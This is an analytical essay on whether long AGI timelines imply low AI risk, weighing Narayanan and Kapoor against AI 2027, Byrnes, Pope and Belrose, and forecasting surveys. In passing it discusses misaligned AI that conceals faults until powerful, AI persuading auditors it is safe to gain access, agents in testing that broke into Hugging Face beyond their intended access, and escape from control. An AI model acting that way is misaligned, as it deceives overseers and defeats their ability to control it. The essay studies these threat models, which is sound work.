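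Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the response mostly talked past them and declined to answer it point by point, but their framework suggests a reply. Mossad is dangerous because it has power, in the form of a state's money, equipment and agents. An equally clever person locked in an empty room is much less of a threat. The two sides disagree about whether a capable system that starts with little access can gain more before anyone stops it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did gain access that nobody had meant to give them.

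### Four ways AI could cause a disaster

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. They think the companies that build and use AI should prevent **accidents**, and that most have commercial reasons to do so, with regulation to fill the gaps. But a company could be so large that its failure hurts everyone. If one AI agent controlled almost every phone and laptop, a single fault might destroy huge amounts of data, and the company going out of business afterward would not undo the damage. This is one reason they want to keep AI from being concentrated in a few companies.

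In an **arms race**, competitors neglect safety to get ahead. American steamboat and meatpacking companies did this until regulators made them bear the costs of unsafe practices. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Safety fared worse in social media, partly because it's hard to prove that a particular app caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to turn out like self-driving cars and others like social media.

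"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries are unlikely to race to deploy unsafe AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen. It compares AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never led to an arms race.

But they leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs its own study. This is a serious omission in an argument about catastrophe. The AI Futures Project points out that the US military appears to depend on models from civilian companies such as OpenAI and Google, so fear of falling behind militarily could stop a government from restraining the whole industry.

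**Misuse** is hard to prevent inside a model because harmful and harmless requests often look the same. A salesman and a fraudster might both ask for a friendly email to an accountant, and the fraudster does the harm later, by combining it with stolen passwords. So Narayanan and Kapoor think training models to refuse dangerous requests will always either block too many legitimate users or let too many criminals through. They put more trust in defenses outside the model, such as email filters and secure browsers. Defenders can also use AI, as Google does to find flaws in widely used software.

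The classic example of **misalignment** is an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which takes over the world to get the materials. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give a system that much responsibility until it had behaved well when less was at stake. For example, if a robot stole paperclips from a store because it had been told to get them quickly, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

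This argument works well for a system too literal-minded to hide its faults, but less well for one that behaves well until it has enough power, as an embezzler may handle the petty cash honestly for years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Testers can examine a model's internal workings, unlike an embezzler's, and more advanced AI is also better at detecting deception.

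The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are so careful about earning trust step by step. Its example is again Grok's untested update.

### Speculative risks and missing probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these dangers. A risk is speculative in their sense if its true probability may be zero and research could establish whether it is. For example, astronomers estimated in early 2025 that an asteroid called YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, if an analyst says there is a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, further observation probably won't settle it, because the outcome depends on events that nobody can foresee.

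A speculative risk can still be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assumptions behind misalignment disasters are false, which makes the risk zero, and a 50% chance that they are true, which makes it 10%. The overall risk is then

0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 10% = 5%

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that my numbers here are arbitrary. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but there is no comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay on such estimates is subtitled "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

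"AI as Normal Technology" also objects to basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. A standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability of a disaster by how bad it would be, but people disagree greatly about how bad extinction is, and nobody knows what restrictions on AI would cost. The paper also argues that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

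The claim that Narayanan and Kapoor rate catastrophe as unlikely is partly an outsider's reading. They say they are describing the median outcome, and someone who gave AI a 10% chance of killing everyone could expect the same median outcome. They also call the risk of bioweapons real and admit that their whole thesis might be wrong. Still, they say that controlling AI isn't particularly hard, which would be odd if they thought catastrophe was likely. They probably consider the risk low but don't think anyone can put a defensible number on it.

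The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Research could also uncover decisive facts about nuclear war, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that.

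More importantly, the AI Futures Project says, deep uncertainty isn't a reason to act as if we were safe. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. One extrapolated its exponential growth and expected a pandemic. The other noted that most of the world, most of the time, doesn't change very quickly, and considered the worst scenarios unlikely. The group thinks people who dismiss AI risk as speculative are making the second camp's mistake, though it concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

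I think the first objection succeeds, because nuclear war and AI seem to differ only in degree. The second is a little unfair. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI's risks and build early-warning systems, and they think hardening power grids and computer networks against criminals would also protect those systems from misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project says it is only inferring that they advise putting such risks aside. The two sides agree on many precautions and disagree mostly when a precaution against superintelligence would make some other danger worse.

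### Resilience or restricted access?

The clearest example is nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy. Here it means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, such as by requiring licenses or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a superintelligence is coming, it seems safer for only a few companies to have powerful AI, so that governments can watch them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting who can build capable models would backfire. The knowledge needed to build them is already widespread, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. If everyone relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging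 open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue these proposals, but cautiously, and would be ready to change them.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with the normal-technology view about jobs but thought that AI's dangers might justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products. The reply argues that the normal-technology view's optimism about misuse depends on the balance between offense and defense (whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more), not on slow diffusion.

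Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software that searches for security flaws. These tools have been "superhuman" for years, finding flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the internet became safe without trouble, since 15-year-olds could once bring down major shopping sites.

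They also think the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such physical bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions might therefore gain a few months, which they accept could help if defenders used the time. They regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure.

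The AI Futures Project had asked in 2025 why spreading a technology widely should make it easier for a government to respond to a shock. After an attack, for example, officials could cut off a terrorist group's money more easily if it moved through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. The essay partly answers this, since patching a hospital's software doesn't require controlling the attacker. It doesn't answer the Mossad objection, because it is about people who misuse AI rather than AI that evades control.

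Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, and they call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. Resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, which the US government isn't known for doing well. Their optimism depends on governments taking advice they have mostly ignored, so a reader could agree with every step of the argument and still think the risk is high.

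### Can AI out-forecast people?

If people with tools already do a task almost as well as it can be done, AI can't do it much better. Narayanan and Kapoor based two predictions on this idea. The first was that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

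Their reason is irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that no amount of skill can remove. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says f, her average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

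Suppose the true probability is 70%. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% would score 0.22. Eliminating all of the second forecaster's avoidable error would reduce her score by only about 5%, so it isn't clear how much better a forecaster must be to "meaningfully" outperform someone. The blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the same improvement can look very small or very large.

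Nobody can observe the true probability of a single election's outcome, so nobody knows how much forecasts can still improve. The AI Futures Project grants that forecasting may be near its limit but sees no reason to assume it is. The group says people in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, and people in 2010 would have thought the same of individual superforecasters.

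AI has caught up quickly at forecasting. In February Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

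None of this quite contradicts the prediction. The results showed parity rather than outperformance, and the Cup covered many kinds of events, including whether any American state would restrict data centers. It also didn't test AI against trained teams. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes such tournament results as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Experts also told Alexander that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash (Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

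The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that forecasting isn't like chess, where heavy computation gives AI a decisive advantage in speed. But the Preseen forecaster considers speed AI's main advantage. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system also read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question.

The prediction is also hard to test because people can use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that advances in AI will often improve the performance of both AI alone and people using it. If the human team may consult the AI it is competing against, it can copy the AI's answer and never do worse. A better test is whether the team outperforms the AI working alone. In chess it hardly does, and if the same became true of forecasting, it would be much harder to argue that people were using AI as a tool.

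### Can AI out-persuade people?

The second prediction was that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". This matters for safety because people who supervise an AI system can't control it if it can talk them into anything. The AI Futures Project replied that someone who had only met people from her own village wouldn't have predicted that anyone could be as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

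The best test so far is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13.

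The AI still did better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted this kind of evidence in 2025. An earlier study had tested whether AI could persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, and they pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. Changing your mind about a policy is an even smaller sacrifice. Neither experiment shows that AI can persuade someone to do something dangerous or ruinous, so neither contradicts their prediction as they worded it.

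Even so, it is less reassuring than it seems. An AI system trying to gain more access doesn't need to make an auditor act against her own interests. It only has to convince her that it is safe, and she may lose nothing by believing that. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger. Unlike their participants, an auditor can take a week, check the claims and ask a colleague. But their result suggests that an AI has an edge over her if it can produce arguments faster than she can check them, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had assumed that speed is irrelevant to most tasks.

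### Harm before deployment

The Hugging Face and AISI incidents more directly challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that harm comes from deployment, because the agents involved were taking tests rather than working for customers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that events like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported even under the European Union's AI law, depending on how regulators interpret it.

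Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an agent with a route to the internet counts as deployed for the purposes of their argument, whatever its developer calls it. They also claimed in their original essay only that risks arise "primarily" from deployment. The stronger outside controls they recommend might have prevented both incidents.

But this reply gives up part of the original case for optimism about deployment, which was that many people have a say in it. Before a hospital uses a new AI system, regulators, managers, doctors and lawyers can all object. During an internal test, the developer's own staff may be the only people who can stop an agent, and they may be busy or competing with another company. Testing was also meant to expose bad behavior while the stakes were low, before anyone trusted the system.

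Narayanan and Kapoor had expected agents trained to pursue a single score over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world, but the Hugging Face agents were both ineffective and dangerous.

The problem would grow if laboratories handed more of their research to AI, because more of the risky work would happen before any customer or regulator was involved.

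## Can you accept long timelines without low risk, or low risk without long timelines?

Narayanan and Kapoor think you can accept either one without the other, because their economic case (better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion) barely overlaps with their safety case (people can control AI without having to align it). In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the economic case seemed to have been more popular, especially with people in charge of AI strategy at companies. They said these people already had similar views but were starting to doubt them because of the hype.

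In the same post, though, Narayanan and Kapoor warned against looking for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. They think both are coherent worldviews, and that combining parts of each may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They also said that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. That would be a strange expectation if their arguments for long timelines and low risk were separate, because one should often fail without the other.

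Someone can believe without contradiction that AI will spread slowly and that it will be dangerous. But Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments for long timelines and for low risk both assume that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. Both also assume that many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society, which delays the benefits and gives people many chances to intervene. Anyone who stops believing these premises should become less confident in both conclusions.

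Suppose a reader is 80% sure of the shared premises. If they are true, she thinks there is a 90% chance that change will be slow and a 90% chance that AI will be safe. If they are false, she gives each a 30% chance. Overall, she gives each conclusion a probability of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

Then change turns out to be fast, which makes her doubt the premises. Her chance that AI will be safe falls to

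(0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 52%

In this example, news about speed should change her beliefs about safety even though speed has no effect on safety. The chance that exactly one conclusion is false (23%) is still about twice the chance that both are (11%). If Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be wrong about everything or nothing, their two arguments must depend more on shared premises than the arguments in this example do.

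### Which premises do double work?

Skeptics of both kinds rely on five main premises, and most of them support one forecast much better than the other.

| Premise | Does it lengthen timelines? | Does it lower risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions adapt slowly | Yes, for impact: firms and laws take decades to adjust | Somewhat: more people can object, but attackers and laboratories don't have to wait |
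| Deep learning has limits | Yes, for capability and therefore impact | Only until someone finds a better method |
| AI systems are weak agents | Yes: they replace few workers | Yes for a takeover, but much less for misuse |
| Control is easy | No, and it may shorten them | Yes: people can limit what even a capable system does |
| AI can't far surpass people who use AI | Yes: no system can clear away every obstacle | Yes: no system can overpower everyone else |

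Weak agency and the limits to superhuman ability are the premises that most support both long timelines and low risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name something close to the second as a shared premise. Without it, a superintelligence might talk regulators out of their objections and might also escape its controls, which would undermine their answers on both speed and safety.

Easy control differs from the other arguments because it could make AI spread faster. If companies avoid AI because it makes too many mistakes, better controls would let a cautious hospital or bank adopt it sooner. The hospital would still have to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, but anyone very confident that AI can be controlled has one less reason to expect long delays.

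### Late but harmful

Marcus has long argued that language models won't lead to AGI by themselves. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that companies had spent roughly half a trillion dollars on the idea, and that pure scaling had failed. But he doesn't conclude that language models are harmless. At a conference in December 2025, he called them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI and complained that "you can't really align them" (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, he discussed systems that "pose a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society".

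Marcus thinks deep learning systems lack dependable knowledge of the world. He therefore expects it to take longer to build AI that can do everything a person can. The same flaw adds to his worries about current systems, because they can't be relied on to follow a rule such as "don't give medical advice that could kill someone".

Marcus breaks the pattern of pairing long timelines with low risk only if "risk" includes more than extinction. In an interview reported by the Taipei Times (2023), he said he wasn't that concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete enough. He was more worried that people were building systems they couldn't control very well, which he thought posed many risks, though perhaps not existential ones. If a survey had asked him only about human extinction in 2023, his answers would have looked much like those of other skeptics.

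Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, is harder to classify. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she denies that AI works as advertised and says that people who predict extinction vastly exaggerate its abilities. She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that these people also underestimate society's ability to respond. But she regards AI as a major societal problem whether or not it works, and she rejects the word "normal" because it suggests that technology follows an inevitable path called progress. She cites the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in postwar America.

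Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and it is ungenerous about inevitability. Narayanan and Kapoor list rejecting technological determinism, the idea that technology alone decides what happens to society, among their core premises. In AI as Normal Technology, they say they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" but feared it wouldn't sound like an alternative to talk of superintelligence. They also point out that powerful technologies such as cars and social media had effects nobody predicted. Watters' real disagreement with them is about who has power over AI and whether those people can be trusted with it, which a long timeline doesn't settle.

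### A more dangerous successor

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts language models as much as LeCun does but is far more frightened of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that no amount of extra data, training or surrounding software will turn language models into a superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to come from a different method, one that learns more as the human brain does, "probably 5 to 25 years" from now. He is baffled that so many people put the chance of doom at 50% or less.

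Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. Its basic design let people invent farming, computers and rockets without a redesign for each task, and the instructions for building it fit into a fairly small genome. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found. He guesses that once someone finds it, people could train a human-level system on something like a single gaming graphics chip.

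Byrnes thinks progress would then be very sudden. *AI 2027* assumes that getting from a promising method to superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years, over no more than about two calendar years. He compares this with AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and little more to go far beyond it. A language model gets a head start by imitating human text, but the new system would have to work everything out for itself, so it might look useless until shortly before it was dangerous.

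This would remove many of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Byrnes thinks the new system might become superintelligent before anyone deployed it, so hospitals, insurers and regulators would have no chance to object. Tens of thousands of people and groups might be able to train one, and governments couldn't prevent this by watching a few giant data centers.

A commenter replying beneath the essay accepts that a new method could speed things up but expects warning signs. The first version would probably be inefficient and need a huge data center, and developers could combine it with language models to get useful results early. Somebody would probably have used a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but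 they still took many years of research to develop. Even AlphaZero would have needed perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing power to get from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

The reply seems right that a simple idea can take a long time to make work. The brain shows that a more efficient way of learning exists, but not that it will fit on one chip or arrive without warning. Byrnes' more extreme numbers are guesses, as he says, and in this essay he doesn't try to prove that language models will fall short. But his position is coherent, and even a milder version of it implies that if today's methods are a dead end, today's systems are poor evidence about how safe their successors will be.

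### How late is a new method?

Byrnes' range of 5 to 25 years isn't very long compared with the centuries that some skeptics expect. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that people who want a new method shouldn't assume it is far away. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a common version of the rule, if t years have passed since the last advance of a certain size, the chance of another within x years is

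P = x / (t + x)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the chance of an equally big advance within three years is 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%. The first two rows of this table, for a 25% and a 50% chance, are Alexander's figures, and the rest come from the formula.

| Advance needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As big as the transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
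| As big as modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| As big as neural networks (1950s) | about 23 years | about 70 years | about 210 years |

Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one. He therefore wouldn't take the last row seriously. He also suspects the rule is too pessimistic about speed, because the number of AI researchers has grown so much, and he thinks companies could use a new method quickly because they already have the computing power.

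His argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that if AGI needs a new idea, it won't arrive in their lifetime. But the rule only estimates when the next big advance will come, and AGI might need two or three. The rule also implies a one-in-four chance that even one advance as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms. So someone who doubts language models could expect AGI at almost any date after the next few years.

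### Safe at any speed

Someone can also expect low risk from AI without expecting long timelines. The researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay that Byrnes discusses in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). They called it a risk worth considering but not the dominant one in the world. Their reasons would apply whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2080.

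Pope and Belrose compare training an AI system with raising a child. Parents can only set an example, reward and punish, yet most children turn out reasonably well. The developers of a neural network have much better tools. They can inspect and adjust every connection, choose everything the system sees during training, and repeat a test as often as they like, wiping the system's memory each time. If part of the network were being used to plot murder, Pope and Belrose argue, training would tend to break up that part and reuse it for something that improved performance.

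Narayanan and Kapoor want to put external limits on what an AI system can do, while Pope and Belrose are optimistic about shaping its goals. Someone could reject one of these arguments and still rate the risk as low because of the other, and neither requires a view about how fast companies adopt AI.

Byrnes gives two kinds of reply. The first is that people may not use an easy solution. Some developers will want a system that pursues a goal as determinedly as an entrepreneur, because they think that is the best way to make money or win a war. Others will trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or want to see what happens. If enough powerful systems escape control this way, it may not help that most are well behaved. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is partly an answer to this, since defenders would also have capable AI.

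He also replies that the evidence comes from language models, which are the wrong kind of machine. A language model's connections don't change while it answers a question, so a tester can repeat an experiment exactly. A brain-like system would keep learning, so earlier test results might no longer apply. Like a person, it could also reach a new conclusion just by thinking, so controlling what it saw would give its developers less power over it. People can also hide a desire for years without their brains removing it.

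Belrose thinks the argument works for almost any system whose insides developers can adjust directly during training, so AGI wouldn't have to resemble a language model. Her claim would cover many possible designs, but the objection about continuous learning is harder to answer, because developers would have to keep checking a system after building it.

Byrnes grants that many of Pope and Belrose's claims would seem plausible to him if future AI were trained the way language models are, though he also finds some pessimistic arguments about such systems plausible. Some of the best evidence that AI will be easy to control comes from language models, which developers can test, adjust and study in detail. The more confident a skeptic of deep learning is that something else will replace language models, the less this evidence can reassure her.

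### LeCun's safer design

LeCun doubts language models but does not fear the later systems that he expects to work better. He thinks language models are hard to control because nobody can guarantee what the next token will be. The planning system in his 2024 slides would instead have to satisfy explicit objectives. Some describe the task, and others are guardrails, which are rules that the system can't change and must take into account in every plan. He thinks this method would be safer as well as better.

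LeCun's position is consistent, and guardrails of this kind would be a real improvement over hoping that a model follows instructions. But someone has to write them, and a guardrail can leave out something that matters to its designers, just as the coffee-fetching robot's goal did. A rule against hurting people works only if the system can predict which actions will hurt people and the rule defines hurting well enough to cover cases its designers never imagined.

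Byrnes thinks that the innate human drives behind compassion might amount to a few hundred lines of code, but that nobody knows what to write. LeCun can answer that engineers don't need to reproduce compassion. They can start with simple rules and weak machines, and correct the rules as they find mistakes. This works only if progress is gradual enough to keep the mistakes small, and Byrnes doubts that it will be.

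Byrnes also worries about how people promote such research. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that people trying to replace language models with something more powerful nearly always describe their work in safety terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". He believes most of them are sincere. But campaigners who attack only language models may end up supporting the work he considers most dangerous.

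### Do extra years make AI safer?

On McAleese's guesses, forty years of alignment research would cut the risk posed by a superintelligence from 50% to 10%. But if the superintelligence used a new method and only a fifth of the research applied to it, the same forty years would lower the risk by 8 points, to 42%.

Much current research might not transfer to AI that isn't built on language models. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. When he opened the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, he had to scroll past 20 posts to find one that didn't depend on language models in some way. His own research is on the brain, which people can study now, before anyone builds a machine that resembles it.

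Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply, because their proposals don't depend on how an AI system is designed. They say their framework isn't specific to language models. A bank can limit which accounts a program may access without knowing how the program learned, and a more secure power grid is harder for any attacker to shut down. Extra years spent on such defenses would help against AI built with a new method, unless that AI improved so quickly that it overwhelmed them.

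Skeptics sometimes defend their lack of urgency by arguing that it's too early to work on AGI safety. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to inventing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They reply that putting off the work is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. If Littman is right, however, a long timeline is less reassuring than it seems, because the years before AGI help only if people can do useful safety work in them. Having plenty of time is therefore not an argument for low risk if it's too early to start.

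The total time until advanced AI also matters less than the speed of the last stage. If twenty years of slow progress on the wrong method were followed by two years of rapid progress on the right one, researchers would have only two years to test the actual system. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy note that even a gradual takeoff might last only ten or twenty years, which is little time to change laws and institutions. Byrnes thinks a 25-year timeline would still justify urgent planning, since people already plan that far ahead for retirement and bridges.

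People can also rely on AI before it is finished. A government afraid of falling behind could connect an unreliable model to its weapons, and the model's unreliability might make the results worse. Narayanan and Kapoor object that figures on AI use in risky professions often exaggerate the danger, because most tasks in those professions are mundane. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check her diagnosis may catch an error, and malpractice law discourages her from simply obeying the chatbot. This argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for armies, which don't face malpractice suits.

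### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control through slow diffusion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI system that plots against anyone. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people lose much of the influence that being needed gave them.

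A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has a strong reason to keep workers healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI produces most of the income, the government can collect its taxes from a few companies and may pay less attention to everyone else. People can still vote, but by then AI systems may write most of the news they read and most of the laws their representatives pass. Each company or ministry that hands a task to AI may be making a sensible decision, and one that refuses may lose to a competitor. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them.

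Long timelines don't by themselves imply low risk, because AI's transformation of society could take fifty years and still end in a permanent loss of human power. In that case, the forecast of a slow transformation would be correct, and the loss would have happened through that transformation.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge because more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI. They can also argue that gradual harm gives voters and governments time to react, as they did with unsafe factories and polluted rivers. They acknowledged in their newsletter that they should have made it clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as for catastrophes. They think the social effects of AI are too hard to predict, so institutions should prepare to adapt. For example, most observers were surprised that AI companions harmed some people, while the widely predicted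 use of AI to manipulate elections hadn't happened by September 2025.

Time to react helps only if people recognize the harm and can still correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of slow institutions is a reason for doubt, since an agency that takes decades to modernize air traffic control may take as long to correct a harmful dependence on AI. Competition can also make it hard for any one firm or country to stop.

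Kulveit and colleagues' argument also has a weak point, because it requires AI to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, not just help them. If AI systems still need people to choose goals and check results, workers and citizens will keep much of their bargaining power. Even if AI does all the work, its owners could keep legal control of it, although that would protect them better than anyone else. If agents learn to choose goals and check results themselves, slow diffusion will slow the loss of influence but won't necessarily prevent it.

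## Do long timelines and low risk estimates go together, and does worldview explain it?

Gary Marcus and Steven Byrnes don't fit the usual pattern, but two exceptions can't show how common the pattern is. A direct test would ask thousands of people when they expect AGI and how likely they think a catastrophe is, then check whether the people who give late dates also give low risks. Much of the evidence instead compares two groups that researchers picked for their opinions, or gives averages for one large group.

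### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

The most detailed evidence comes from the 2023 debate between skeptics and worried participants, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes. The skeptics came from the institute's earlier tournament on threats to humanity, where each had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also paid for the project, made the first recommendations. The group later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), in *Risk Analysis*.

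Choosing people for their opposing views exaggerates a correlation, just as height would seem to predict weight almost perfectly if you compared only the tallest and shortest children in a school. The two groups also came from different professional circles, which could explain why they differed on both timelines and risk.

Both groups were about 90% sure that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, so the skeptics' low risk estimates didn't come from thinking it was centuries away. The groups could still have disagreed about when it would arrive this century, with one expecting it in 2035, for example, and the other in 2085.

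They did expect AI to take until about 2450 to displace humans as the main force in the world. But that question is close to a question about risk, because in most scenarios where AI wipes out humanity, it first becomes more powerful than people. Anyone who expects that to happen in 2450 will almost have to give a low probability of extinction by 2100. Some of the correlation between these two forecasts therefore comes from how the questions are worded.

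### Safe, or only later?

A skeptic might give a low risk estimate for this century because she thinks AI is safe, or because she thinks the danger will come later. The organizers asked several questions that help distinguish these two reasons.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
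| AI causes at least one of several severe outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The first two rows show that the definition of catastrophe matters a little. Many skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places, so they considered mass death more likely than extinction. But the groups' estimates remained far apart even when the definition allowed for some survivors.

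The groups' estimates were much closer on the question in the last row, which also covered less extreme outcomes such as very low well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the worried group put most of theirs before 2100.

"Later" can't be the whole explanation, though. If the skeptics had spread their 30% perfectly evenly, about 2.3 percentage points would fall in the 77 years before 2100:

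30% × 77 / 1,000 ≈ 2.3%

That is about twice the 1% they gave for AI killing most of humanity and about twenty times the 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. Some of the 30% must come from outcomes less extreme than extinction, or from a danger that grows over time.

One skeptic, whom the organizers call James, said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the next few centuries. In his view, it would take a long time to build AGI, more time for it to become misaligned, and then a long time for it to try to kill everybody. His reasoning about how a disaster would unfold resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy, where every stage between invention and social change takes time.

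Some of the skeptics also objected to the label. One said that a 1% risk was a high risk. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. A person can think catastrophe is less likely than an AI safety researcher does and still think the world is being reckless.

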